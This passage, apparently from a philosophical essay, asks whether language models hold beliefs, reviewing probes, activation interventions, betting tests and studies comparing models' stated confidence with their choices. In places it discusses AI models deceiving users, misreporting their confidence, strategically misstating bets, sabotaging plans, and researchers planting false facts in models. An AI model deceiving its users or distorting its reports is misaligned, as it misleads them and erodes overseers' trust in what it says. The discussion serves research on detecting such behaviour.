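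In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel considers the suggestion that the two views hardly conflict, since people may get their dispositions by having representations. He finds this too concessive, arguing that the mind is messier than the representationalist picture suggests. Suppose Kate's father believes that his daughter is at school. He also believes that she is at JFK Elementary, that Kate is there now and that Kate is in Ms. Salinas's class. Either he has stored all of these beliefs separately, or he has stored one and can quickly derive the rest, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out which. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel adds that representationalists must also explain exactly which of the near-duplicates caused a given action.

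On causation, he replies that "because" doesn't always name a mechanism. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and that a curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that dispositions can explain and predict, as when a man's conscientiousness explains why he has no credit card debt, but they reasonably deny that this shows how his behaviour comes about. "The assistant chose Tuesday because it doesn't believe the museum is closed" might help a user predict the next plan, but it wouldn't help a developer find which part to repair. Still, a developer can want to know the mechanism without agreeing that the belief is the mechanism.

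In the 2016 post, Schwitzgebel concedes that if scientists ever identified a structure that people have whenever they believe a given thing, he would abandon dispositionalism that day. He thought cognitive science was nowhere near finding one. His remark is newly relevant with language models, because researchers can record and alter everything that happens inside them.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

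Suppose researchers train a probe on the assistant's activations to predict whether the museum mentioned in a request is open on the day in question, and the probe is right for 98 of 100 new requests. This shows that somebody with access to the activations can work out whether the museum is open, but not that the assistant works it out.

The probe may have learned the museums' opening hours itself instead of finding them in the model. Activations normally carry a lot of information about the words of the request, and a powerful enough probe could learn the hours from its own training labels. Goldstein and Levinstein raise this worry about the Othello network, where probes identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A powerful probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and worked out the board using rules it had learned during its own training.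 In the museum case, researchers can guard against this by testing the probe on museums that were absent from its training, whose hours it could not have learned.

That precaution doesn't help if the assistant has computed the closing day but the rest of the network doesn't use the result. Similarly, a mechanic can tell from the wear on a car's tyres what roads it has travelled, but the wear doesn't steer the car. Philosophers call a state that has causes but no relevant effects epiphenomenal.

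The probe may also detect something other than what its trainers intended, as the truth probes that failed on negated sentences apparently did.

### The intervention test, step by step

In Herrmann and Levinstein's rainy-day example, the model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The example is hypothetical and simplified to two-dimensional activations, but it shows what a real intervention would involve.

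The researchers run the model on sentences they know to be true or false and record the activations. A simple way to find a candidate "direction of truth" is to subtract the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones: θ = μ(true) − μ(false). Next they give the model the rainy-day prompt without intervening, and it recommends the umbrella. Then they replace the activation h that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" with h − αθ, where α sets how far h moves towards falsity. They change nothing else, let the model finish its computation and read the new answer.

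Switching to the newspaper because it gives some temporary protection would make sense for a system that still aims to keep the user dry but no longer treats umbrellas as a way to do it. If the model recommended the apple or produced gibberish, the edit might simply have damaged it. In a companion example, the model has to say whether to buy a $50 or a $75 record player to save money. After an edit that pushes "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, it picks the $75 player "because it is cheaper", so its reasoning is intact and only the fact it starts from has changed.

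A careful experimenter would also push the activation equally far in a random direction and, separately, alter the model's representation of an unrelated fact, such as that apples grow on trees. Neither change should affect the choice of umbrella.

The sentence about umbrellas doesn't occur in the rainy-day prompt, so no words mark where the model represents it, and the researchers have to find h themselves. This practical difficulty is typical of tests of use, because using a fact means relying on it when nobody has mentioned it.

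For the museum assistant, researchers should instead push "the museum is closed on Tuesdays" towards truth, with h + αθ, and see whether the visit moves to Sunday or Monday. Pushing it towards falsity would tell them little, because the plan already doesn't reflect it. If the visit moves, the state can affect plans, but that doesn't show that it tends to, because the assistant doesn't ordinarily use a state that affects plans only when artificially pushed.

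### What the interventions have found

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran a test of this kind in 2023. They found candidate directions of truth by the averaging method, then asked a model to judge statements such as "Paris is in France". According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark compared the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False" with and without an edit that pushed the activations towards falsity for true statements and towards truth for false ones. If edits like these systematically make the model's judgements worse, the direction affects its output. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that the interventions could change whether a model treated a statement as true or false, and that sufficiently large models had a clear linear structure for truth.

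This answers the worry about tyres for these models and statements, but it covers only what the models state, because they had to give a verdict in every trial.

According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues later argued that models have two truth directions rather than one. The first separates true from false statements in general and carries over to new topics, while the second depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Friedman and Duede list a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues among those suggesting that researchers can overcome many of the problems with negation. They see no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

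Researchers at Anthropic came closer to a test of use in 2025 with circuit tracing, which follows the internal steps from a prompt to an output. They build a simplified copy of the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and trace which features activate which others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that the model answered some factual questions by combining separately stored facts, as Goldstein and Levinstein report. For example, to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model needs the fact that Dallas is in Texas, which isn't in the question. A model that gets to the answer through that fact is using it. The researchers also found features for rhyming words that became active before the model wrote the line leading up to them, so information about a later word was already available while the model chose the earlier ones. However, a trace is only as accurate as the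 simplified copy, and it explains one output at a time.

Another recent method, the activation oracle, is a language model that researchers train to take in activations and answer ordinary questions about them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this partly addresses the worry about epiphenomenal findings, because researchers no longer impose their own category in advance. The method seems to help more with choosing categories than with showing that a model uses the information. An oracle might correctly report that the assistant's activations contain the Tuesday closing even if the assistant doesn't use that information in its plan.

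### From representations to action

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world. They find evidence that models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation. These include having internal states that carry information, affect output and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. For example, researchers could recover where places are and when events happened from Llama 2's activations.

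Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that models have beliefs, because nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they regard it as an open question whether models have these. One piece of evidence that they do is that coding agents break an objective into parts, run tests and try something else when a plan fails, which is naturally described in terms of what the agent believes about the code. But models can also behave very differently when someone slightly changes the wording of a prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. It affects representationalists too, since a representation that doesn't consistently guide behaviour across prompts may not play the role of a belief.

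They nevertheless expect representationalists to have an easier time settling the matter, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. Friedman and Duede disagree, arguing that probes are too coarse to identify beliefs even with complete access. People sometimes take a claim as a premise for practical purposes without believing it, and a probe that separates true sentences from false ones would probably respond the same way whether the claim was believed or only taken as a premise. We tell the two apart in a person by changing the evidence or the stakes and watching what the person does. A probe trained in one setting also can't show that a model holds a belief in some contexts but not in others.

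Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark using an electric field and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt, and when they applied those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want research on language models to begin with behaviour too. They propose to vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can call and how much of the earlier conversation it can see.

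A tester could ask the museum assistant for the same trip in different words, delete its earlier reply about Tuesdays before asking for the plan, or let it buy the tickets as well as plan the visit. If the assistant avoided Tuesday only while its earlier reply was still in the conversation, it would be relying on that text and not on anything it had learned in training. A probe trained on the original conversation could easily miss this.

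The objection works well against probes used alone. It is weaker against interventions, since researchers can make the same edit in many different contexts. Behaviour can also mislead. An assistant might avoid Tuesdays in every test only because the itineraries in its training data did, and watching it plan more trips to the same museum wouldn't reveal this habit. Researchers could tell it that the museum now closes on Mondays instead of Tuesdays and see whether it starts to offer Tuesdays. If it doesn't, it may be following the habit, or it may have failed to process the new information. Editing the activation that represents the closing day, if researchers can find it, would help distinguish between these explanations.

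## Separating what a model believes from what it aims at

An assistant that schedules a museum visit for a Tuesday, when the museum is closed, may be acting on its belief about the closing day. If it wanted the trip to fail, Tuesday would be the best day to pick. The plan suggests that the assistant lacks the belief only if we assume that it wants the trip to succeed.

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this difficulty in 1957, Geach in reply to Ryle. They argued that no particular behaviour follows from a belief alone, because what people do also depends on what they want. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and hears that she will be at a party this evening, so we expect him to stay away. If he hoped to meet her, the same belief would lead him to go.

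Part of the objection is that the definitions can be circular. Stalnaker's definition of belief mentions desires, and if we define a desire as a disposition to act in ways that one believes will bring something about, that definition mentions belief. Functionalists usually avoid this circularity with a technique that goes back to Ramsey. They describe the whole network of causes and effects that connects perception, belief, desire and behaviour, and define belief and desire together as whatever occupies their respective places in it. This solves the problem with the definitions, but someone who has seen only one plan still has to guess both the belief and the desire behind it.

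Deception makes the guessing harder. Suppose a guide who sells walking tours outside the museum tells visitors that it is open on Tuesdays, knowing that they will find it closed and have a morning to fill. The use criterion rightly counts him as believing that it is closed, because he relies on that belief when he lies. The objection therefore doesn't refute the criterion, but it does mean that an observer can't conclude that a planner isn't using the closing day just because the plan would be bad for the visitor.

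A second request can help separate belief from aim. Suppose we ask the assistant many times for a good trip, and many times for a trip on which everything goes wrong. An assistant that uses the closing day and follows instructions will avoid Tuesday for the good trips and choose it for the bad ones. One that ignores the closing day will choose Tuesday about a third of the time in both cases. A saboteur will choose Tuesday for the good trips and probably avoid it for the bad ones, unless it suspects a test and follows instructions.

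### A system that mostly talks

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us predict the third. With animals, we can usually observe the actions and assume the desires. If a dog that we assume wants food creeps up to the kitchen counter, we can infer that it believes there are sausages there. It is much less clear what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. One might say that it wants to reduce its prediction error, since developers trained it to do that. Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that animals aim to maximise their genetic fitness, which a dog doesn't think about.

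Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. When Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, gave a wrong letter, it often went on to explain that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model lying to prevent harm would hardly admit this to the user. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma had instead settled on a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to reply with a single letter. Whether the letter was a lie or a compromise, it is poor evidence of what Gemma takes the right answer to be.

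When people's words and actions conflict, we tend to trust the actions. Someone who says the museum is closed on Tuesdays and then queues outside it on a Tuesday gives us reason to doubt the statement. Smith and colleagues point out that a model that only converses takes no actions of this sort. It can easily contradict itself, but then we have two statements, and it isn't obvious which one represents its belief.

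The distinction between stating and using only partly solves this. Suppose the user asks for a cheerful leaflet about the city, and the assistant writes that the museum welcomes visitors every day. The user didn't ask about Tuesdays, so this looks like a failure to use the fact that the museum closes that day. But it is also an assertion, and the assistant may have been aiming at cheerfulness more than accuracy.

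Role-play raises the same problem in a more extreme form. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has failed to report a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents in his care are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, and describes its own posture and calm expression. As Smith and colleagues argue, the model seems to have been writing fiction, and a character's line is weak evidence of what the writer believes.

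A model can use even a stated probability to serve an aim. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated each other and stated how confident they were of winning. Their stated confidence differed most from their private reasoning when they gave it as a public bet, and in some cases a model wrote in that reasoning that it was betting strategically.

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act through tools, because a coding agent has more opportunities to do something that conflicts with what it says. That would make it easier to tell which output is the action, but the agent's aim could still be as unclear as a chatbot's.

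### Fixing the aim with a bet

In a blog post, Smolin's co-author Wilder observes that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. He concludes that we need a standard for how a rational agent with a given belief would behave. Decision theory provides one. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if they had probabilities and values and chose the option with the highest expected value.

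With a language model, researchers can remove one of the unknowns by stating the aim in the prompt. Suppose they tell the model to maximise its score and offer it a bet that gains r points if an event occurs and loses 1 point if it doesn't. Declining scores nothing. If the model gives the event probability p, its expected score from accepting is

p·r − (1 − p)·1 = p(r + 1) − 1

The bet's expected gain is above zero when p > 1/(r + 1). At odds of 2:1, where r is 2, the bet is worth taking if the event is more than one-third likely. At 19:1, the event only has to be more than 5 per cent likely.

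Suppose a model says that the event is 60 per cent likely but refuses the bet at 2:1, which gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. At that probability the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, so a risk-neutral model, which goes by expected score alone, would accept. The refusal could mean that the model's real degree of belief is lower than 60 per cent, but it could also mean that the model gives more weight to losses than to gains. If a lost point counts k times as much as a gained one, a model that does hold the 60 per cent belief will refuse when 0.4k is greater than 0.6 × 2, or when k is greater than 3.

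Raising the odds won't show which explanation is right. With k = 4, a model that gives the event a 60 per cent chance starts to accept once r exceeds 2.67. So does a model that weights losses and gains equally but gives the event only a 27 per cent chance. To separate them, researchers can offer a bet *against* the event. The first model will accept only at odds above 6:1, because it thinks the event is likely and weights losses more heavily than gains. The second will accept at any odds above 0.375:1. A model that aimed to lose points would be easier to spot, since better odds would make it less willing to bet.

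This only works if the model understands the bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-4o was given a short prompt asking for fair odds on its own answers, it offered 1:1 in 81 per cent of cases, apparently because it misunderstood betting odds. A model that misunderstands odds could refuse a good bet without having a low degree of belief or an unusual aim.

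### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, each model read a patient's profile, including age, weight and smoking, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to find out who the werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and predicted whether one condition would produce a higher average result than the other.

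They made sixteen separate requests about every case.

| Request, in the medical version | Number |
|---|---|
| Give the probability of kidney disease as a number | 1 |
| Choose one of five ranges that contains the probability | 1 |
| Choose one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" | 1 |
| Decide whether to screen the patient, with no further guidance | 1 |
| Decide whether to screen, given a probability above which to do so | 4 |
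| Accept or decline a bet that the patient has the disease | 4 |
| Decide whether to screen, given how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one | 4 |

The last three rows set the same threshold for a risk-neutral agent. They are an instruction to screen at a probability of 20 per cent or more, a bet at 4:1, and a rule that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The other three versions set thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

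Smolin and Wilder write the hidden degree of belief as z and link it to each yes-or-no decision j by

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(x) is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. For a given patient, z must be the same across all the requests. For a given request, α and β must be the same across all the patients. So z plays the part of the belief, while α and β describe how the language model turns a belief into a choice, which is where its aims come in.

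The threshold is the value of z at which the language model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its choices change around that value. Suppose the threshold for the 2:1 bet is one-third, as it should be, and z is 0.6. The model accepts the bet 90 per cent of the time when β = 2, but only 63 per cent of the time when β = 0.5, because its choices are noisier.

After fitting these parameters, Smolin and Wilder tested them on held-out cases. They inferred z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. These models' chance of saying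 yes rose only weakly and unevenly with z, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of z.

Smolin and Wilder also predicted kinds of decisions they had not used to fit the formula. This addresses the possible objection that a flexible enough account of a model's aims will fit any set of choices after the fact. For example, they could fit the formula to the screening thresholds and error costs in two domains, then predict bets in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but were less accurate for weaker ones. Giving each case a second hidden number barely changed the predictions. One would expect it to help if the choices had depended on both the probability of disease and a separate concern that varied from patient to patient.

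The thresholds show how well a model adopts the aim in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail, had thresholds closest to the instructed ones. Weaker models had different thresholds for requests that should have been equivalent, and often needed a higher probability before accepting a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain this. They also suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't reliably turn them into the right numbers or apply them as the prompt specifies.

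On this account, a model that says 60 per cent and refuses 2:1 odds may still have a stable degree of belief. It may accept bets when z is higher and refuse them when z is lower, but with the threshold in the wrong place. The behaviour of the assistant in the museum case is harder to explain this way. If its degree of belief that the museum is closed on Tuesday is as high as its reply suggests, its threshold would have to be very far off for it to choose a Tuesday visit when Sunday and Monday are free.

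A model can also reach different degrees of belief from the same evidence on different runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without committing to a number. They generated five chains of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which chain came before. They also predicted decisions from probability answers, and the reverse. The predictions were generally better when both followed the same reasoning, but were still better than chance when the answers came from a different run. So the model's weights and the evidence account for part of a degree of belief, and the rest can arise during reasoning. A report is weaker evidence about a choice in a different run than about one in the same run, whatever one takes the believer to be.

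### Testing a report without knowing the aim

An instruction fixes a model's aim only if the model follows it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) don't assume that it does. They test whether some aim, within broad limits, would make a model's choices fit the probabilities it reports. They derive two conditions and prove that choices and reports meeting both are indistinguishable from those of some roughly rational agent that believes what it reports.

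The first is that the report should contain all the information the model has that bears on the outcome and affects its choice. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100. If about six of those 20 have it, the diagnoses add nothing to the reports. If 12 have it, the model was using information it had left out of its 30 per cent estimate to pick out patients who were more likely to be ill, and no aim of the permitted kind can explain that omission.

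The second condition requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the chance that the model chooses action a when it reports p, and let d_a be how much more that action is worth to the model if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum of q_a(p)·d_a over all the actions must not fall as p increases. The researchers don't need to know the values of d, because they can search for any values that satisfy the condition.

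This replies directly to Chisholm and Geach, because the tests can count an agent as using accurate information about the world without anyone first identifying its aims. A malicious doctor who tells sick patients they are well and healthy patients they are ill could meet both conditions, with the values of d reversed. So could a travel assistant that wanted its users to find locked doors.

The tests allow a model's aims to depend on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on other details of the case. Without this restriction the tests would rule nothing out, since one could always say that the model wanted to do exactly what it did with that patient. The restriction also means that some habits will look like knowledge. If a model screens everybody over 60 because a guideline says so, but gives too little weight to age in its reported probabilities, its choices will carry information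 that its reports lack. Yamin and colleagues accept this on the grounds that nothing observable separates a preference that tracks illness from a belief about illness.

The researchers ran the tests on four diagnostic tasks, concerning heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers compared predictions of illness based on the model's reported probability alone with predictions based on both that probability and the model's action. Adding the action reduced the prediction error by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others.

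Yamin and colleagues call the discrepancies small for the strongest models, which is fair as an average, but they differ greatly between tasks. On heart disease, the reduction was 22 per cent for DeepSeek and 10 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Results on the second condition were better. Choices moved clearly in a consistent direction in nine of the sixteen combinations and violated the condition in only one, Llama on fever.

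They also checked whether the reports agreed with one another. For instance, a patient's overall probability of disease should equal the weighted average of the probabilities one would give after learning whether some further fact is true. The models fell well short of this, and those that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well here. So a model's reports can predict what it will do fairly well while lacking the coherence that Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief-like state.

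Passing the tests doesn't show that a report is sincere. Suppose a model always reports half of its real degree of belief, and diagnoses the disease when its real degree of belief exceeds 40 per cent. An observer will see it diagnose whenever the report exceeds 20 per cent, so the tests can't distinguish it from a more cautious doctor who reports honestly. Smolin and Wilder's instructed thresholds can, at least if the model follows its instructions. A model that halves its reports would switch at a reported 20 per cent when told to say yes at 40 per cent. The strongest model in that study switched close to the instructed points, which is some evidence against this kind of misreporting. Neither method would detect a model that distorted its reports and its choices to the same extent.

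### Models that bet against their own confidence

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between reports and choices. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, gave seven models open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They recorded each model's confidence both by asking for it and by reading it from the token probabilities in its answer. Then they showed the model the market's odds, gave it a budget and told it what to maximise.

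Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70 per cent and the market gives it 50. If the model's goal is to maximise expected money, it should stake everything on yes. If the goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses, the best stake is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 40 per cent of the budget. When told to maximise the logarithm, most models placed bets that were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. Poor arithmetic could explain a stake of the wrong size, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models bet on the right side. No model did so more than 79 per cent of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

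Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin toss, so the task itself didn't confuse them. Their bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9 between the sides they took under the two aims. The bets consistently followed something other than the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured.

The market's odds may be part of the explanation. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance and then learns that the market's odds imply 50 has some reason to revise the forecast, especially when the prompt describes the market as fair. But a model that fully adopted the market's figure would have no reason to prefer either side, so it is hard to see why the GPT models took the wrong side most of the time.

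Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models changed them. A consistent model should defend an answer more often the more confident it is in that answer. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of this pattern) to 1 (perfect consistency), GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions when confidence was measured from token probabilities, meaning it tended to abandon answers more often when it was more confident in them.

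This test does not show what a model aims at, because a model that aims to please its user has a reason to give way whatever it believes. When the researchers told the open models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest, average consistency rose by 0.12 on the measure that estimates confidence from repeated answers. Asking the models to add a confidence figure to their replies raised it by 0.19. So the prompt accounted for some of the apparent gap between belief and behaviour, but much of the gap remained.

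These results have two main explanations, and Pal and colleagues think both are probably partly right. The measured confidence may not be the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no settled belief to act on. Their comparison of methods gives some support to the first explanation. Stated confidence was far better calibrated than token probabilities (closer to how often the models were right) but fitted the models' behaviour less well, so a measure can be well calibrated without capturing the belief that a model acts on.

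The findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. Pal and colleagues tested older and mostly weaker models, and Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models handled bets badly. Better models may close much of the gap, but the tasks are too different to be sure. Models still seem to have trouble declining to answer, for example. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model should answer only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models can often state their uncertainty accurately, yet keep answering when the penalty for mistakes is severe, as if there were almost no penalty.

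The paper concludes that the models lack the agency or strategy to act on the risk. Training may also have given them a tendency to answer that is too strong for a penalty in the prompt to override. In that case, the researchers would have stated an aim that the models didn't adopt, and the models' choices would be poor evidence against the confidence they report.

### Evidence in the prompt and facts in the weights

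Even if a single number predicts all of a model's reports and choices, that number may not be a degree of belief about the world. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes tests on short factual questions. One measure of Gemma 4 31B's stated confidence distinguished questions the model answered from questions it declined with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the score was 0.52. The stated confidence seems to have reflected how ready the model was to commit to an answer, and had almost no relation to whether the answer was right.

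Smolin and Wilder's hidden number might likewise measure a readiness to say yes about a given patient. But that readiness would have to respond to thresholds, costs and odds as a probability should, and predict what the model says when asked how likely the disease is. Ramsey would have called a readiness that did both a degree of belief. The case for calling Gemma's reported confidence a degree of belief is weaker, because the study connects it with only one kind of choice.

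A representationalist can accept all these predictions and still ask what produces the behaviour. In their argument about deception, Smith and colleagues imagine a table that stores a language model's responses to a huge range of inputs. If the table covered all of Smolin and Wilder's prompts, it would give the same answers as the original model, and the same hidden number would predict them equally well. Someone who thinks a table can't believe anything will want to know more about the original model before saying that it can. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results but deny that these are evidence of belief.

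The medical experiments have a more practical limitation as a guide to the museum case. The patient's details were in the prompt both when the model gave a probability and when it made a decision. The models did need stored knowledge, such as how age affects the risk of kidney disease, but the researchers weren't testing whether a model would overlook a fact it could state. The decision prompts also named the disease, and an instruction to screen a patient whose probability of kidney disease is at least 10 per cent comes very close to asking for that probability. Smolin and Wilder told the models to give their reasoning before they chose, so a model could write down an estimate and then apply the rule to it. The travel assistant gets no such reminder about opening hours. A model could do well on all sixteen requests and still send its users to a closed museum because it didn't take the hours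 into account.

Researchers could adapt the bet to separate an assistant's beliefs from its aims. They might ask it to plan a day for a traveller who is free only on Tuesday, where a successful visit to any attraction earns r points and a failed one loses 1 point, whatever the reason. In a separate conversation, they would ask how likely the museum is to be open on a Tuesday. If the assistant says 5 per cent, it should leave the museum out of the plan unless r is above 19. If it keeps including the museum when r is 2, risk aversion can't be the reason, since a risk-averse planner would leave the museum out. The assistant might be sabotaging the plan, which the researchers could check by reversing the scores so that failed visits earn points and successful ones lose them. An assistant that plans the visit equally often under both rules isn't using its 5 per cent estimate to choose, whatever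 its aim.

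## The first answer: the model does not believe it

Suppose we know that the assistant wants the trip to go well, and it still schedules the museum for Tuesday. The simplest explanation is that it doesn't believe the museum is closed on Tuesdays and has only learned which sentence follows a certain question. A child can similarly learn to answer "1492" when a teacher asks when Columbus sailed, without knowing whether that was before or after the Romans.

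### Recitation and inference

The child can't tell whether Columbus might have met Julius Caesar, and wouldn't find it odd if a film showed Columbus catching a train. Someone who believes that Columbus sailed in 1492 can answer the question and object to the train, though nobody prepared them for either. A belief can combine with anything else a person believes, so there is no fixed list of the conclusions it can help produce.

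In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich used this openness to separate beliefs from what he called subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs. One of his examples is a rule of grammar that a speaker follows without being aware of it. Suppose she comes to believe that if English has this rule, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would conclude that he is mistaken. She doesn't draw this conclusion, even though she applies the rule whenever she talks, because the rule isn't available to her general reasoning.

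Stich also held that people have conscious access to their beliefs and can normally report them, which they can't do with subdoxastic states. The speaker's rule lacks both this access and a belief's wide use in inference. If we leave consciousness aside, the assistant has something like the access, since it can report the closing day, but its plan suggests that it lacks the wide use in inference. Anyone who denies that the assistant has the belief must therefore give more weight to inference than to report. A good reason to do so is that a single stored answer could produce the report but couldn't cover every inference in which the closing day might matter.

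However, one bad plan doesn't show that the fact about the closing day is as isolated as the rule of grammar. The speaker can use the rule in almost none of their reasoning, whereas we have seen the assistant miss only one inference. People also sometimes fail to put together two things they believe. Stich's contrast supports denying that the model believes a fact only if that fact hardly ever combines with anything else.

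### Doubts about bare language models

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, made a broader case against attributing beliefs to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For Shanahan, belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood and to change one's mind in response to evidence from the world. A bare language model only continues text and has no way to check that text against the world.

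The argument would commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy if it rested only on the fact that models predict words, because a system might use beliefs to predict them. The point about evidence is stronger. But few people now use a bare model, and Shanahan himself allowed that there is a better case for attributing beliefs to a larger system with access to the outside world. A travel assistant that can look up opening hours has some of that access.

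His argument would apply equally to an assistant that planned around the closing day, so it can't explain what is wrong with this assistant. The same is true of the doubts about whether a model's words have meaning.

### Whether a model's states answer to truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a model could represent the world without believing anything. They start from the idea that each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not defective just because it is false, but believing it would be, even if the belief made you more confident in the kitchen.

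According to Hofweber and colleagues, the standard for the states inside a model trained only to predict text is whether they help the model assign the right probabilities to the next token. A true picture of the world will often help with this, but a false and simpler picture would meet the standard better if it predicted the text better. Truth is then at most a means to better prediction, so none of the states are beliefs.

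Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models that have only learned to predict text generally don't have beliefs, but that models with certain further training may well have them. They think that when people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings, its internal states acquire the function of contributing to true answers. A camera could have a similar effect by making the states respond to what is in front of it. So could training on text that developers chose because it was true, although text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough.

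One could object that human raters reward what they think is true, and that a camera conveys only how things look. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this needs more work, but point out that similar doubts arise about people, whose senses also give them only appearances. The objection seems to rule out beliefs in models only if it also rules them out in us.

The museum assistant has had this further training, so the argument about truth gives little reason to deny that it has beliefs, but the argument may help explain the mismatch. Suppose the raters checked the assistant's answers against the facts but judged its itineraries by how varied and pleasant they sounded. Truth would then be the standard for the states that shape its answers, but perhaps not for those that shape its plans. Training on web text could have the same effect, since that text includes both the museum's opening hours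 and itineraries that ignore them. Hofweber and colleagues note that when such a model is inconsistent, it is hard to tell whether it has failed to be rational or succeeded in modelling inconsistent text.

Their account of degrees of belief makes it clear that they don't require use. To find how strongly a model believes P, one asks it whether P is the case and adds up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". Call this sum as(P), for assent, and the corresponding sum for dissent ds(P). The degree of belief is

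cr(P) = as(P) / (as(P) + ds(P))

The calculation leaves out replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as advice to check the website. If the assistant would agree with a probability of 0.72 that the museum is closed on Tuesdays and disagree with a probability of 0.03, its degree of belief is 0.72/0.75, or 0.96. It would still be 0.96 if the assistant scheduled the museum for a Tuesday in every plan it made. Hofweber and colleagues call what they measure "revealed belief" and say that the method wouldn't work on a model that lies. Someone who accepts the use criterion would add that it also doesn't work on a model that repeats a claim without using it.

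### Planting false facts in a model

We can't usually tell how a model came to state a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by planting false facts in models and measuring how far each one spread. They drew partly on Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief-like states.

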